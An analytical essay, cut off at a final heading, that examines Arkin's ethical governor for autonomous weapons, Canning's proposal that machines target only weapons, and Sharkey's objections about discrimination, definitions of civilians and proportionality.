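The first reason in Arkin's *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, a magazine article from spring 2009, is that a robot does not need to protect itself. If a car speeds towards a checkpoint and ignores the signal to stop, it may contain a bomb or a frightened family, and a soldier who waits to find out may die. A robot can wait, because an army that loses it has lost only equipment. Arkin therefore wanted designers to make the robot hold fire whenever the identification was uncertain.

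A robot would also feel no anger or desire for revenge. It could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress settle on a story about what is happening and then ignore or distort whatever contradicts it. Arkin cited this as a probable factor in 1988, when the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. He also argued that robots would have better sensors, could combine information from many sources faster than a person can, and might report crimes by the soldiers they worked alongside, which would deter some of those crimes.

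These reasons apply unevenly to aircraft. A Predator's crew is in no danger and has no need to shoot first, so removing the crew brings no advantage in that respect. Better sensors and faster data processing can help a human crew too. The remaining reasons, emotion and scenario fulfilment, still apply because remote crews are not immune to human failings. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a 2010 article, Arkin cites press reports that blamed a drone crew for civilian deaths in Afghanistan. He also worries that distance makes killing easier, because people who kill from far away can avoid thinking of their victims as human.

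Arkin's standard was whether a machine would obey the law better than soldiers do in comparable circumstances; he did not expect it to be perfectly ethical. *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009), a survey of the ethical issues funded by the US Navy, accepted this as the right goal and called it "a low standard to satisfy, though a profoundly important hurdle to clear".

A fair comparison of soldiers and machines has to include malfunctions as well as crimes. Lin and colleagues recount that a South African army robotic cannon malfunctioned in October 2007, killing nine of the army's own soldiers and wounding 14. The comparison also has to include how often soldiers and machines would be sent to attack. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill civilians in 5 of every 100 attacks and machines in only 3. If a government orders 300 attacks by machine instead of 100 by soldiers, because none of its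 own people are at risk, the number of wrongful attacks rises from 5 to 9. Arkin's 2009 article lists easier entry into war among the objections but does not answer it.

### The evidence about soldiers

Arkin relied most on a survey of American soldiers and Marines in Iraq that the Army Surgeon General's office published in November 2006. About 10% reported mistreating civilians by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary, and 17% agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Well over a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade or get important information. Just under 10% said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission.

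| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

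The finding that best supports Arkin's argument is that troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels. Troops who had lost a team member also committed more violations. A machine would not feel the anger linked to this misconduct.

For Vietnam, Arkin cites a 1975 sociological study that counted men who had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of non-combatants. They made up 8% of those in light combat, a third of those in moderate combat and all of those in heavy combat. Arkin calls the numbers staggering, but they include witnesses, so one murder committed in front of a platoon of thirty would add all thirty men to the total.

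The Iraq survey has a similar limit, since it measured attitudes and fairly minor violence, not unlawful killings. It also covered troops on the ground in a counter-insurgency, where civilians were everywhere. According to *Robot warriors to get guide to ethics* (2009), a blog post that quotes a news story from that May, Arkin instead designed the governor for a more traditional war in which civilians have left the area and anyone who points a weapon at American troops is a target. The survey therefore gives little idea of how often soldiers break the law in the kind of fighting where a machine might replace them.

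Some crimes in war are deliberate rather than the result of lost self-control. Arkin's list of reasons people kill civilians includes revenge and recklessness, but also genocide, punishment meant to force obedience, and strategic advantage. He considers such thinking alien to artificial intelligence. But a government that kills civilians as a policy could write that policy into the machine's rules, or leave out the governor. Arkin wanted robots to be able to refuse unethical orders, but this would not help if the people giving the orders had also written the rules.

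Human feelings sometimes prevent killing, too. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, of whom 15% had fired at the enemy, although 80% had the opportunity. Historians have since disputed this figure. Arkin uses it to show how hard it is to make people fight. But if the figure is even roughly right, replacing those soldiers with machines would remove their reluctance to kill as well as their anger.

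### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's group placed the governor between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. It is named after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. The governor cannot start an attack, but it can block one, change how the aircraft carries it out, or request an alternative from the planning software.

Each time the aircraft's behavioural controller proposes an action, such as firing, an *evidence generator* first turns data from sensors, maps and mission orders into a new set of logical statements. Examples are "the target is inside the kill zone" (an area where commanders have authorised attacks) and "the target is near a medical facility".

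The governor then retrieves its rules. Long-term memory holds the rules drawn from the law of war, and changing them requires permission from two people. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the mission. Each rule is a logical formula and is either a prohibition or an obligation. For example, the prohibition that protects cultural property is true if the software has identified a target near a cultural landmark.

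The recognition software must also supply a level of certainty, λ, that an object belongs to a class such as "combatant". Commanders set a minimum level, τ, for each class before the mission. If λ is below τ, the aircraft may not fire, although it may manoeuvre to get a better view.

If F₁ to Fₙ are the active prohibitions and O₁ to Oₘ the active obligations, the aircraft may fire only if:

λ ≥ τ, and every F is false, and at least one O is true.

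Under the last condition, the aircraft may attack a lawful target only if someone has ordered it to attack that kind of target. Soldiers can often choose whether to fire at a lawful target, but this machine would have no such discretion. The governor tests the prohibitions first, so an obligation can never outweigh one. Two people acting together could still override a refusal through a separate component called the responsibility advisor.

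An attack that passes these tests goes to the *collateral damage estimator*. This program starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and checks each position from which the aircraft could release it. It rejects any position that would violate a prohibition, such as one from which the blast would damage a hospital. For the rest, it estimates the damage to buildings and the number of casualties, then selects the one that would cause the least harm.

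The estimator then compares that harm with a limit set by the target's military necessity, which is rated from 1 to 5. Level 1 permits no collateral damage, level 2 low damage, levels 3 and 4 medium damage, and level 5 high damage. If the harm exceeds the limit even from the best position, the estimator repeats the search with the next most effective weapon. If no weapon is left, the governor forbids the attack.

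The final component, the *lethality permitter*, either passes on the command to fire or blocks it. If it blocks the command, the aircraft continues its mission and the governor reports which rule stopped the attack.

Much of the difficulty of proportionality lies in setting those five levels. A machine could calculate the least destructive way to hit a target, but people would have to judge how many civilian deaths the target is worth when they set the levels and limits. Arkin's group invented the values for illustration, but they show how easily such a table can depart from the law. Level 5 permits high damage without any upper bound, whereas the law forbids excessive harm however important the target is. A target's importance can also change within minutes. A bridge may be vital only until the enemy's last tank has crossed it, but a machine using a level entered before take-off would still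 rank it as vital.

### An invented case

Suppose an aircraft is looking for a truck that carries rockets. Its commander has set the threshold at 0.90, ranked such trucks at level 2, and ordered the aircraft to attack any it finds in the kill zone. It finds a vehicle there, and the recognition software gives a certainty of 0.85 that this is a rocket truck. That is below the threshold, so the aircraft is not allowed to fire and circles to get a better view.

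The certainty rises to 0.95, but the truck is now parked beside a hospital. A prohibition covers targets near medical facilities, so the permitter blocks the attack. The commander's order makes no difference, because the governor stops before it checks the obligations.

The truck then drives on to an open road with a few farmhouses nearby. No prohibition now applies, and the order obliges the aircraft to attack. The aircraft has a bomb with a 90% chance of destroying the truck and a small missile with a 60% chance. The estimator evaluates the bomb first. It would kill an average of four civilians if released from one position and two if released from another. Suppose the designers count less than one expected death as low damage and one to five as medium. Even two deaths would be medium damage, which is too high at level 2, so the estimator evaluates the missile from the same two positions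 and gets 0.8 and 0.2 expected deaths. The governor selects the position with 0.2 and permits the attack.

If the commander had ranked the truck at level 3, the result would be worse for the people in the farmhouses. Medium damage would be acceptable, so the estimator would select the bomb, with two expected deaths, without evaluating the missile, which would cut the expected deaths by 90%. The prototype's search was supposed to minimise collateral damage, but its algorithm starts with the most effective weapon and minimises damage only for the first one that meets the limit. A programmer could make it compare every weapon before choosing, but someone would then have to decide how much chance of destroying the target to give up to spare a life.

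### The simulated missions

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor in MissionLab, its laboratory's simulator. A simulated unmanned aircraft flew a fixed route with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. It could attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. All the targets had a military necessity of 2. The researchers set the controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so only the governor could prevent an attack.

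In the first mission, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The rules counted a cemetery as cultural property, so the governor blocked the attack and reported the reason.

In the second, harder mission, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition ruled out attacking the convoy, and an order to engage enemy convoys created an obligation to attack. The estimator rejected a release position from which the bomb would have damaged the hospital. It found another that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi, and the governor permitted the attack.

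The people in the taxi may have been at risk only because of the order in which the algorithm searched. In the invented weapon data, the bomb had a 90% chance of success against a small convoy and could harm civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire had a 20% chance and a radius of 20 feet. If the four missiles' chances of success were independent, firing all of them would have had a 59% chance of stopping the convoy, probably without hurting anyone in the taxi. A commander might well have preferred that option, but the search did not have to reach it once the bomb had met the limit.

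The simulated missions showed that the software could apply its rules when it had correct information. Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, the final report to the Army, describes them as a way to evaluate whether the governor was feasible. The project also demonstrated, in simulation, software that used a numerical model of guilt to change the aircraft's behaviour.

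But the enemy in the scenario was already identified, so no camera had to tell soldiers from other mourners at the funeral. Nobody tried to surrender or to deceive the aircraft. No pilots flew the same missions for comparison, so the project did not measure whether the machine met Arkin's standard of doing better than people.

### The assumption about identification

The weakest part of Arkin's case is that the governor depends on other software to identify targets. His group acknowledged the major assumption that machines would eventually identify targets accurately, and measure their own uncertainty, despite the confusion of war. The governor's rules do not correct errors that the recognition software makes with high certainty. Suppose that software assigns a certainty of 0.95 to each object in a set, but only 70% of them are lawful targets. All of them would pass a threshold of 0.90, or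 even 0.94, and 30 in every 100 attacks would hit something that is not a lawful target.

Missing information creates a different danger, because the governor can protect a hospital only if the hospital is in its data. If doctors have opened a clinic in a school and nobody has updated the map, the governor lacks the statement that would trigger the prohibition and evaluates the prohibition as false. The aircraft may then attack, even though it would have held fire if the software had reported doubt about the target.

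When enemies surrender or are wounded, the algorithm also reclassifies them as non-combatants and sends friendly forces a request to take them prisoner, but another program must first detect the surrender. In 2010, Arkin listed reliable discrimination between combatants and non-combatants among the "daunting problems remaining". Sharkey and other critics doubted that engineers would solve it.

Arkin replied that he was writing about the long term. In his 2013 article *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he considered better-than-human conduct attainable, "but not soon and not easily". He saw no fundamental scientific barrier, and argued that declaring such machines impossible does not make them so, since supersonic aircraft, space stations and self-driving cars were also declared impossible. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims to have proved the task impossible,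 but it is weak evidence that the task is possible, because the list leaves out inventions that failed.

He also restricted the machine to narrow, well-defined situations, where it would work alongside soldiers and would not need a person's full moral abilities. He calls this "bounded morality". Identification is much easier in such situations, as in Guetlein's example of tanks in an empty desert. But soldiers there also have few civilians to harm, so the machine would save few lives. The humanitarian gain would be greatest in crowded towns, where identification is hardest.

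Some of this gain is possible without autonomous weapons. A governor could check each shot a remote pilot proposes and block any that would damage a hospital marked on the map. It would need the same data and have the same blind spots as a governor on an autonomous weapon, but a person would still have to decide to attack. *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2019), a roadmap by experts who disagreed about autonomous weapons, accepts that artificial intelligence could improve compliance with the laws of war and reduce harm to non-combatants. A veto over human pilots would be one way to do that. It would not solve the problems of jamming and speed that interested the military planners, but Arkin's argument was about protecting civilians.

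### The moratorium and the missing field test

In 2009 Arkin opposed giving up the research but left it to international society to decide whether to allow the weapons. By 2013 Human Rights Watch, ICRAC and others were calling for a ban, and Arkin made his position more specific, supporting a moratorium that Christof Heyns, a United Nations special rapporteur, had proposed that April. Under it, armies would not deploy the technology until it met international standards.

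Arkin thought a ban premature because research might show that the machines protected civilians better. If so, he argued, there might even be a moral duty to use them, and he pointed out that Human Rights Watch had urged armies to use precision-guided weapons in cities for a similar reason. He also doubted that anyone could enforce a ban, and recalled that Pope Innocent II had banned the crossbow in 1139. But he did not oppose a ban in principle. In a shorter version of the article, IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he accepted that international society might choose to remove such weapons from the battlefield. Two years later, in the published exchange *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, he wrote that he was "not Pro" lethal autonomous weapons.

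A moratorium of this kind needs a test for when it can end. Arkin's standard compares how often soldiers break the law in a certain type of attack with how often the machine would do so in the same type. The Iraq survey does not provide the soldiers' rate, and the MissionLab missions do not provide the machine's. Arkin did not exaggerate what he had built. In 2013 he called the work "baby-steps" and described the prototype as a proof of concept tested in simulation. He told Communications of the ACM that researchers get little or no feedback on such projects and that he did not know whether the Defense Department would use his.

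More than a decade later, *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* used the same convoy, hospital and taxi to illustrate a method of testing. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, including two Lockheed Martin engineers, wrote the paper in 2024 or later with DARPA funding. A simulator would generate many variants of a mission and score the weapon's behaviour in each. A score of 0 would mean that the proposed use is illegal, 1 that it meets the minimum a military lawyer would accept, and higher numbers would show how far it exceeds that minimum. Letters would mark conduct beyond what the law requires, such as a deliberate effort to reduce civilian deaths. Testing many variants would be a real improvement on staging two missions, but the baseline is now a lawyer's opinion instead of the record of human soldiers, and the tests would still take place in a simulator.

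Neither this paper nor Arkin's earlier ones report a trial of the governor on a real aircraft. Researchers with access to video from past Predator and Reaper missions could make a first comparison with people without using live weapons. They could run recognition software and a governor on the recordings, then compare the attacks the governor would have blocked with what the crews did and what investigators later found on the ground.

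## The case for machines that attack weapons but not people

Arkin's governor would work only if software could tell combatants from civilians. In 2006 the Navy engineer John Canning proposed a rule that would remove most of the need for software to do this. An armed machine could attack an enemy's weapons without human approval, but a person would have to approve every attack aimed at people.

The proposal grew out of talks between engineers and lawyers. In *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!* (2009), Canning recalls that his employer, the Naval Surface Warfare Center, invited Navy and Pentagon lawyers to Dahlgren, Virginia, in September 2003 to discuss machines that "could decide for themselves when to pull the trigger". According to *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems* (Canning and Dabringer, 2010), the Navy's lawyers intended to require a person in the loop for any armed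 unmanned system meant to target people. They might let a machine fire by itself if it targeted only the "bow" or the "arrow", and not the "archer". Canning and Dabringer doubted that a machine with Arkin's governor would pass a legal review, because it would target people. They also thought nobody could be sure its software was free of bugs.

### The rule and its purpose

Canning's argument in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* starts from the cost of requiring human approval, which effectively "welded" an operator to each armed machine. He called this a "performance- and cost-killer" for anyone who wanted large numbers of them.

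His remedy was to "let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". The machines could target weapons of every kind, from rifles to warships, even while people were using them. He also proposed a switch, which he called "Dial-a-Level", but did not specify who could operate it. It would change the system from autonomous fire at weapons to remote control for attacks on people, such as enemy commanders.

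Canning's machine would first warn the enemy, perhaps through a long-range loudspeaker, and might use non-lethal force to drive people away from their weapons before destroying the weapons. A soldier who dropped a rifle and walked away would be safe even if the machine's software could not recognize a surrender. This is an advantage over the governor, which needs another program to detect a surrender. However, a wounded soldier lying on top of a rifle would not be safe from Canning's machine.

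The number of operators the rule would save depends on the enemy. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had few heavy weapons, so drone crews mostly hunted people, and those attacks would still have needed an operator. A major power has radars, missile launchers and ships, which aircraft could attack without one. The rule therefore suits the suppression of air defences, the main mission planned for J-UCAS. An aircraft with a jammed link could still attack a missile battery, but not a column of infantry.

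One of Canning's slides is hard to reconcile with the rule. He expected armed robots to draw fire and wanted them to shoot back, reasoning that "hostile intent is already established". The slide's instruction is "Kill the source". When the source is a man with a rifle, a machine that follows this instruction without human approval is in effect attacking a person.

### What the law allows and what Canning would allow

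Canning summarised the law in a two-by-two table, based on whether an object is a valid military objective and whether the people there are. If both are, as with a tank and its crew, an attacker may target both. If a rocket launcher is among civilian bystanders, the attacker may target only the launcher. If an enemy officer is walking past a bakery, the attacker may target only the officer. If neither the object nor the person is a military objective, the attacker may target neither.

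Canning redrew the table for autonomous machines and changed two of the four cells. The entry for the officer outside the bakery changed from "target people" to "won't target", so the machine would need a human decision for that attack. The entry for the tank and its crew changed from "target all" to "target things, but not people". Canning presented these changes as a deliberate restriction, tighter than the law of war.

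The tables can be used only after someone has worked out which cell a situation belongs in. Canning knew this was difficult, and on another slide he asked how to tell a cruise ship from a warship. In the case of the launcher, the machine would also have to judge whether the harm to the bystanders was excessive, so the rule makes no progress on the problem of proportionality beyond Arkin's work.

### The weapons he cited as precedents

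Canning argued that American forces had used such weapons for years and that this established a legal precedent. He gave five examples.

A ship's crew fired the Tomahawk anti-ship missile, in service from 1983 to about 1992, towards the place where they expected an enemy vessel. Near that place, the missile weaved from side to side, scanned for radar signals from ships, and used its own radar to lock on to one. The CAPTOR mine, in service from 1979 to 2000, waited underwater, ignored surface ships, and released a homing torpedo when its sensors detected the sound of a passing submarine.

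Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot all use radar to defend against attack from the air. In its Auto-Special mode, Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, can automatically detect an incoming missile or aircraft, fire at it, check the result, and fire again if necessary. Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun that shoots at missiles and aircraft that have got past a ship's other defences. Patriot, the Army's ground-based missile system, also has a fully automatic mode, which Canning justified by the speed of incoming missiles. A missile at five times the speed of sound covers about a mile a second, so a crew whose radar finds it 50 miles away has about 50 seconds to respond.

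These weapons show that American lawyers had accepted machines that fire without approval for each shot. They are weaker precedents for other uses because, as Canning explained, lawyers review a weapon for how it is meant to be used. The Navy's legal handbook accepted missiles that fly beyond the horizon only if their sensors, or targeting data from elsewhere, were good enough to discriminate between targets. A mine that hunts submarines easily meets that condition, since almost no civilians travel in submarines. The condition is harder to meet in the air, where airliners fly as well as bombers. The Vincennes, which shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, was an Aegis ship, although its crew made the decision to fire. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets.

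### Whether the software was new

StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2009), published a few weeks after the Flight Plan, also cited older weapons in reply to people alarmed by the plan. It said that software that finds and attacks targets without human intervention had been "in service for decades". Its earliest examples were Second World War torpedoes that homed on the sound of ships, followed by seabed mines with sensors for noise, pressure and metal, which navies could set to explode only under certain types of ship. Its main airborne example was the cruise missile. Guetlein had made a similar point in 2005, noting that the public seemed to accept torpedoes and cruise missiles, and expected fears of newer weapons to fade through "social conditioning".

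The mines support the claim because, once laid, they select their victims with no further human action, but the cruise missile doesn't support it because a person has already chosen its target. Even Sparrow, who opposed autonomous weapons, accepted in *Killer robots* that fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other modern long-range weapons.

The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, the small jet-powered missile that never entered service, is a better test. In March 2000 StrategyPage wrote that it might be the key to "an entirely new kind of warfare", in which people do not directly pick the targets. In 2009 the site described this ability as old.

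*Smart Weapons*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes the goal as a missile that would cost no more than $30,000 on average and fly at least 90 miles to hunt missile launchers, air defences and armoured vehicles. Its warhead could take three forms, and the software would choose one to suit the target. According to an FAS programme summary, each missile would search 50 square kilometres and each fighter would carry 16 missiles. The software on one fighter's missiles could therefore look for targets across 800 square kilometres, roughly the land area of New York City.

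Warwick reported on FlightGlobal that in an early trial, an unpowered version released from a light aircraft 1.8 kilometres away picked out a Scud missile launcher from an array of tanks. Those were all military vehicles, and civilian traffic makes the task much harder, even for good software. Suppose the software recognises every launcher and mistakes one truck in a hundred for a launcher. In a desert with 5 launchers and 20 trucks, it would make a false match in about one search out of five. In a district with 5 launchers and 1,000 trucks, it would pick out the 5 launchers and about 10 trucks, so about two-thirds of its matches would be wrong.

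According to SpaceWar's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005), Lockheed Martin later tried adding a data link and a human operator in the loop, and redirected the missile in flight during an October 2005 test.

StrategyPage could have chosen stronger airborne examples. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation, points to Harpy, which Israel built in the 1990s and sold to China and others, and to Britain's Brimstone missile of the early 2000s. Brimstone missiles can find vehicles within a defined area and coordinate which vehicle each will strike. Both weapons were in service by 2009, and civilian vehicles can resemble Brimstone's targets.

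| Weapon | Targets | Area searched | Time | Civilians at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTOR | Submarines | Water around the mine | Weeks or months | Almost none |
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | Ships | Sea around an expected position | Part of one flight | People on merchant and passenger ships |
| Phalanx | Missiles and aircraft | Air close to the ship | Seconds for each attack | Few |
| Aegis and Patriot in automatic mode | Missiles and aircraft | Air for tens of miles around | As long as the crew leaves the mode on | Airline passengers |
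| Low Cost Autonomous Attack System | Launchers, air defences, armoured vehicles | At least 50 square kilometres of land | Up to 30 minutes | Anyone in or near a similar vehicle |
| Aircraft forecast in the Flight Plan | Air defences, aircraft, strategic targets | A whole mission area | Hours | Anywhere from almost none to a city's population |

Weapons that selected their own targets were therefore old by 2009. A reusable aircraft that did so over land for hours, against many types of target, would have been new, and the record of mines and shipboard guns is a poor guide to how often it would hit the wrong thing. StrategyPage also cited the Air Force's success with automatic landing software, but a runway has a known, fixed location, whereas an enemy can move a target or disguise it as a civilian building such as a school.

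### Rifles, crews and trucks

Canning's proposal reached the press in April 2007, and journalists immediately focused on what would happen to a person holding a targeted rifle. In *Robot Rules of War*, Trimble imagined a machine that spots an insurgent with an AK-47. The machine may destroy the rifle, and if the insurgent also dies, the death is "collateral damage". The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* likewise concluded that a robot could disarm people by prying the guns from their "cold dead hands". Trimble added that lawyers in the Office of the Secretary of Defense denied any knowledge of the proposal or interest in it.

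Canning got his legal answer from Craig Burton, an Air Force major at the military's school for lawyers. Burton explained that in many situations an attacker may target the gun, the person holding it, or both, and "legally there's no difference". Canning and Dabringer similarly reply that the crew of a tank or warship is a legitimate target, so a limited number of crew deaths may be acceptable.

This is correct about enemy soldiers, but it removes much of the legal reason for the rule. The lawyers worried that a machine could not tell an insurgent from a civilian, and aiming at the rifle does not help with that. A farmer who guards sheep with an AK-47 is a civilian, and his rifle is not a military objective. The software would have to identify who was holding the rifle before it could determine whether the rifle was a target. "Collateral damage" is also the wrong term for the insurgent's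 death, because the legal limit on incidental harm protects civilians. If the person killed is the farmer, the machine has attacked the wrong target.

Canning would have preferred not to kill the person holding the weapon. His "dream machine" would march up to an enemy soldier, take the rifle, saw it in half, hand back the pieces and wish the soldier a nice day. More practically, Canning and Dabringer suggest using Active Denial, a beam that painfully heats the skin, to separate people from the weapons they carry. When a weapon has a crew aboard, a machine could disable it without killing them, by wrecking a ship's steering or putting a hole in a tank's gun barrel. These are the most humane ideas in the proposal, but they were of little use to the aircraft of the time, because a Predator's missile could not destroy a rifle and spare the person holding it.

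The principle "let men target men" is also hard to apply to crewed weapons. The Register pointed out that radar has trouble telling a piloted jet from a missile. Canning could answer that a jet is a weapon whether or not it has a pilot. But that reasoning would also let a machine sink a warship with 300 sailors aboard, even though the machine would be barred from shooting one unarmed officer.

Many military objectives were not built as weapons, because the law defines them partly by their use. A pickup truck becomes one when fighters mount a machine gun on it, and a house becomes one when they fire from its windows. Guetlein's reluctance to use autonomous weapons against targets with civilian uses applies here too, since sensors measure heat, shape or sound, which are only indirect evidence of use. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, examined this problem in a 2019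 paper on "target profiles", the patterns of sensor data that trigger an attack. If a weapon homes on the heat of any vehicle engine, civilian cars fit its profile as well as armoured vehicles do, and a commander who uses it where the two mix could cause serious civilian harm.

### The comparison with landmines

Canning also pointed to landmines. Most countries have given up anti-personnel mines, while anti-tank mines remain legal and cause much less dispute. He took the difference as a sign that the objection is to targeting people rather than weapons. In 2006 he wrote that the essential problem with anti-personnel mines was that they stay lethal for decades. By 2010 he and Dabringer were arguing instead that such mines cannot tell a soldier from a child.

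The earlier explanation does not account for the difference, because anti-tank mines can also stay lethal for decades, so the later one is more convincing. Article 36 gives 10 kilograms as a typical trigger weight for an anti-personnel mine and 150 for an anti-vehicle mine. A toddler is heavy enough to set off the first, but hardly anyone on foot is heavy enough to set off the second, although a school bus would. States have tolerated anti-vehicle mines even though these cannot distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. Without much better recognition software, a weapon following Canning's rule would have the same limitation.

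Some later treaty proposals also treat people and objects differently. The group Article 36 proposes prohibiting systems that target people and requiring users to control where and for how long any other such weapon operates. Larkin (2011), a Navy lieutenant, also considered the setting in the thesis *Brave New Warfare*, concluding that autonomy and lethal force worked best together against weapons systems and aircraft in "highly scripted environments". Larkin expected more trouble in counter-insurgency.

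## The case that machines cannot judge whom to attack

Arkin's governor depends on other software to identify combatants, and Canning's rule depends on software that can tell weapons from harmless objects. Noel Sharkey, the Sheffield roboticist who argued against Arkin at the RUSI event, thought engineers had built neither kind of software and were nowhere near doing so. In a newsletter article of winter 2008, he objected to Canning's rule, saying that a robot cannot aim at a weapon without aiming at the person using it, and might not recognise a weapon at all. For example, a child offering to share an ice cream with a robot could look like a threat.

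Sharkey had worked in artificial intelligence for about 30 years and was known in Britain as a judge on the television series Robot Wars. According to Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009), he became aware of the military plans in early 2007 and spent six months reading them. In a newspaper article that August, summarised in The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality*, he called for international legislation and a code of ethics.

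His argument has three parts, which he usually presented together: that sensors and software cannot tell civilians from fighters, that nobody has a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could use, and that proportionality is a human judgement with no objective calculation behind it. Better technology could overturn some of these claims but not the others, so it helps to separate them.

### What sensors can show

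Robots at the time carried cameras, infrared and temperature sensors, sonar and lasers. Sharkey wrote in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009) that these sensors might show that something was human, but not much else. Laboratory systems could recognise faces and expressions, but not on people moving in real time. British teenagers were already defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets.

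In *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics*, a short article for the journal Science, Sharkey (2008) limited the claim to "a close-contact encounter" and thought judging whom to attack was hardest in urban insurgencies. He accepted that if all enemy combatants wore clearly marked uniforms, the problems might not differ much from those of ordinary bombing.

Sharkey thought that identifying insurgents takes an understanding of what people intend and are likely to do next, so better cameras would not be enough. His examples were children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. Software that detected every rifle correctly could still get both cases wrong. The fighters at the graveside may be lawful targets, so the second example is more about restraint than about telling fighters from civilians. Arkin's simulated aircraft did hold fire at a funeral, but only because its data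 marked the place as a cemetery.

Sharkey compared the planned robots to an existing weapon, the BLU-108. It parachutes towards the ground until an altitude sensor fires a rocket that spins it upwards. It then throws out four warheads at right angles to one another. Each warhead uses an infrared sensor to find hot objects such as vehicles and a laser to check their profile. If the weapon were dropped over a town, the warheads would destroy buses, cars and lorries. In Sharkey's view, it stays within the law only because a person decides where to drop it.

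He expected that robots over the next 25 years would be no better at telling civilians from combatants, but would travel much further. A BLU-108 covers 820 feet in every direction, or about a fifth of a square kilometre. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System would have searched about 50 square kilometres, 250 times that area. An officer who drops a BLU-108 on a tank column has a fair idea of what else is nearby, but can hardly know everything that is in an area of 50 square kilometres.

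In August 2008, the US Air Force asked industry for small guided munitions that could "reacquire" a target. Sharkey also warned that if a targeted truck overtook a school bus, such a munition might target the bus instead.

Better technology can overturn much of this part of the argument, and to some extent it has. In 2008, Scientific American's *Robotics Prof Sees Threat in Military Robots* gave picking a cow out of a barnyard scene as an example of what computers still could not do, but ordinary phone software can now do it.

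Understanding what people intend is a harder problem. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, thought that robots might achieve limited discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years. But he suspected that discrimination at a human level, with common sense and awareness of the battlefield, might be computationally intractable, meaning that no practical amount of computing would be enough. He allowed that an unforeseen discovery could change this view. Human brains already discriminate at this level, if imperfectly, so it's hard to see how anyone could prove it impossible for a machine.

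### A definition a programmer could use

A computer can carry out any procedure that someone can write down in full. The rule "If civilian, do not shoot" is easy to write, but the program also needs a test for "civilian", and Sharkey found none in the law. The Geneva Convention of 1949 relies on common sense. Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as a person who does not belong to certain categories of combatant, and under it a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt.

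The main difficulty is that programmers lack a reliable test for combatants. If they had one, the negative definition would be workable, because everyone who failed the test would be a civilian. A uniform comes close to being such a test in a war between regular armies. In an insurgency, the distinction depends on whether someone belongs to an armed group or is taking part in the fighting, and a picture may show neither. A programmer could turn the rule about doubt into a threshold, as Arkin did, but the treaty does not say how much doubt is enough to treat someone as a civilian.

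Sharkey's objection holds only if software needs a written definition of a civilian. Modern recognition software learns from thousands of labelled examples, and it can recognise a cow without anyone having defined one. So the lack of a written definition no longer prevents engineers from building software that sorts people into civilians and fighters.

But the software can only be as good as the labels it learns from. People who easily agree on which photographs show a cow may disagree, even after an investigation, about which men in a village are fighters. Software that learns from disputed labels will reproduce one side's view of who counts as a fighter.

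### How many deaths a target is worth

Sharkey argued that the legal ban on "excessive" civilian harm could not serve as a specification for a program. Someone would have to assign one value to killing an insurgent and another to the lives of nearby children, and neither law nor science provides either value.

The attacker must also allow for the chance that the target is not there, which depends on the reliability of every informant in the chain. Sharkey cited Operation Phoenix, an American programme of the Vietnam War, in which South Vietnamese officials put people on the assassination list to escape gambling debts or settle family quarrels. In 2002, CIA operators mistook a man in Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden and fired a missile from a Predator. The missile killed three people, later reported to be local men looking for scrap metal.

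In 2012 Sharkey distinguished an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a weapon to do the least harm, for which the American military already had software called "bugsplat". The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. Suppose 200 children are in a school near the target. The software might find a bomb that would kill 50 of them instead of all 200, but someone must still decide whether the target is worth 50 children's lives. In Arkin's design, people deal with the hard problem in advance, when they rank the targets.

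Better sensors will not overturn this part of the argument, because although better data can improve the forecast of how many people an attack will kill, no measurement can determine how many deaths destroying a bridge would justify.

However, people have no formula either. Sharkey called the calculation impossible and then observed that commanders have to make such decisions almost daily. The lack of an objective answer doesn't show that a machine's decisions would be worse than a commander's. Sharkey makes a better point when he argues that a responsible commander who can take in the whole situation should decide, which is a moral claim that no test of software could refute.

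He also proposed a rule to discipline human judgement, adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. The commander should decide without knowing the nationality, religion or ideology of the people likely to die. If the commander would decide differently on learning that American schoolchildren might be visiting the village, the commander was giving too little weight to the village's own children. Software might follow this rule more consistently than people do, because a programmer can leave nationality out of the data.

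### The call for a debate in August 2009

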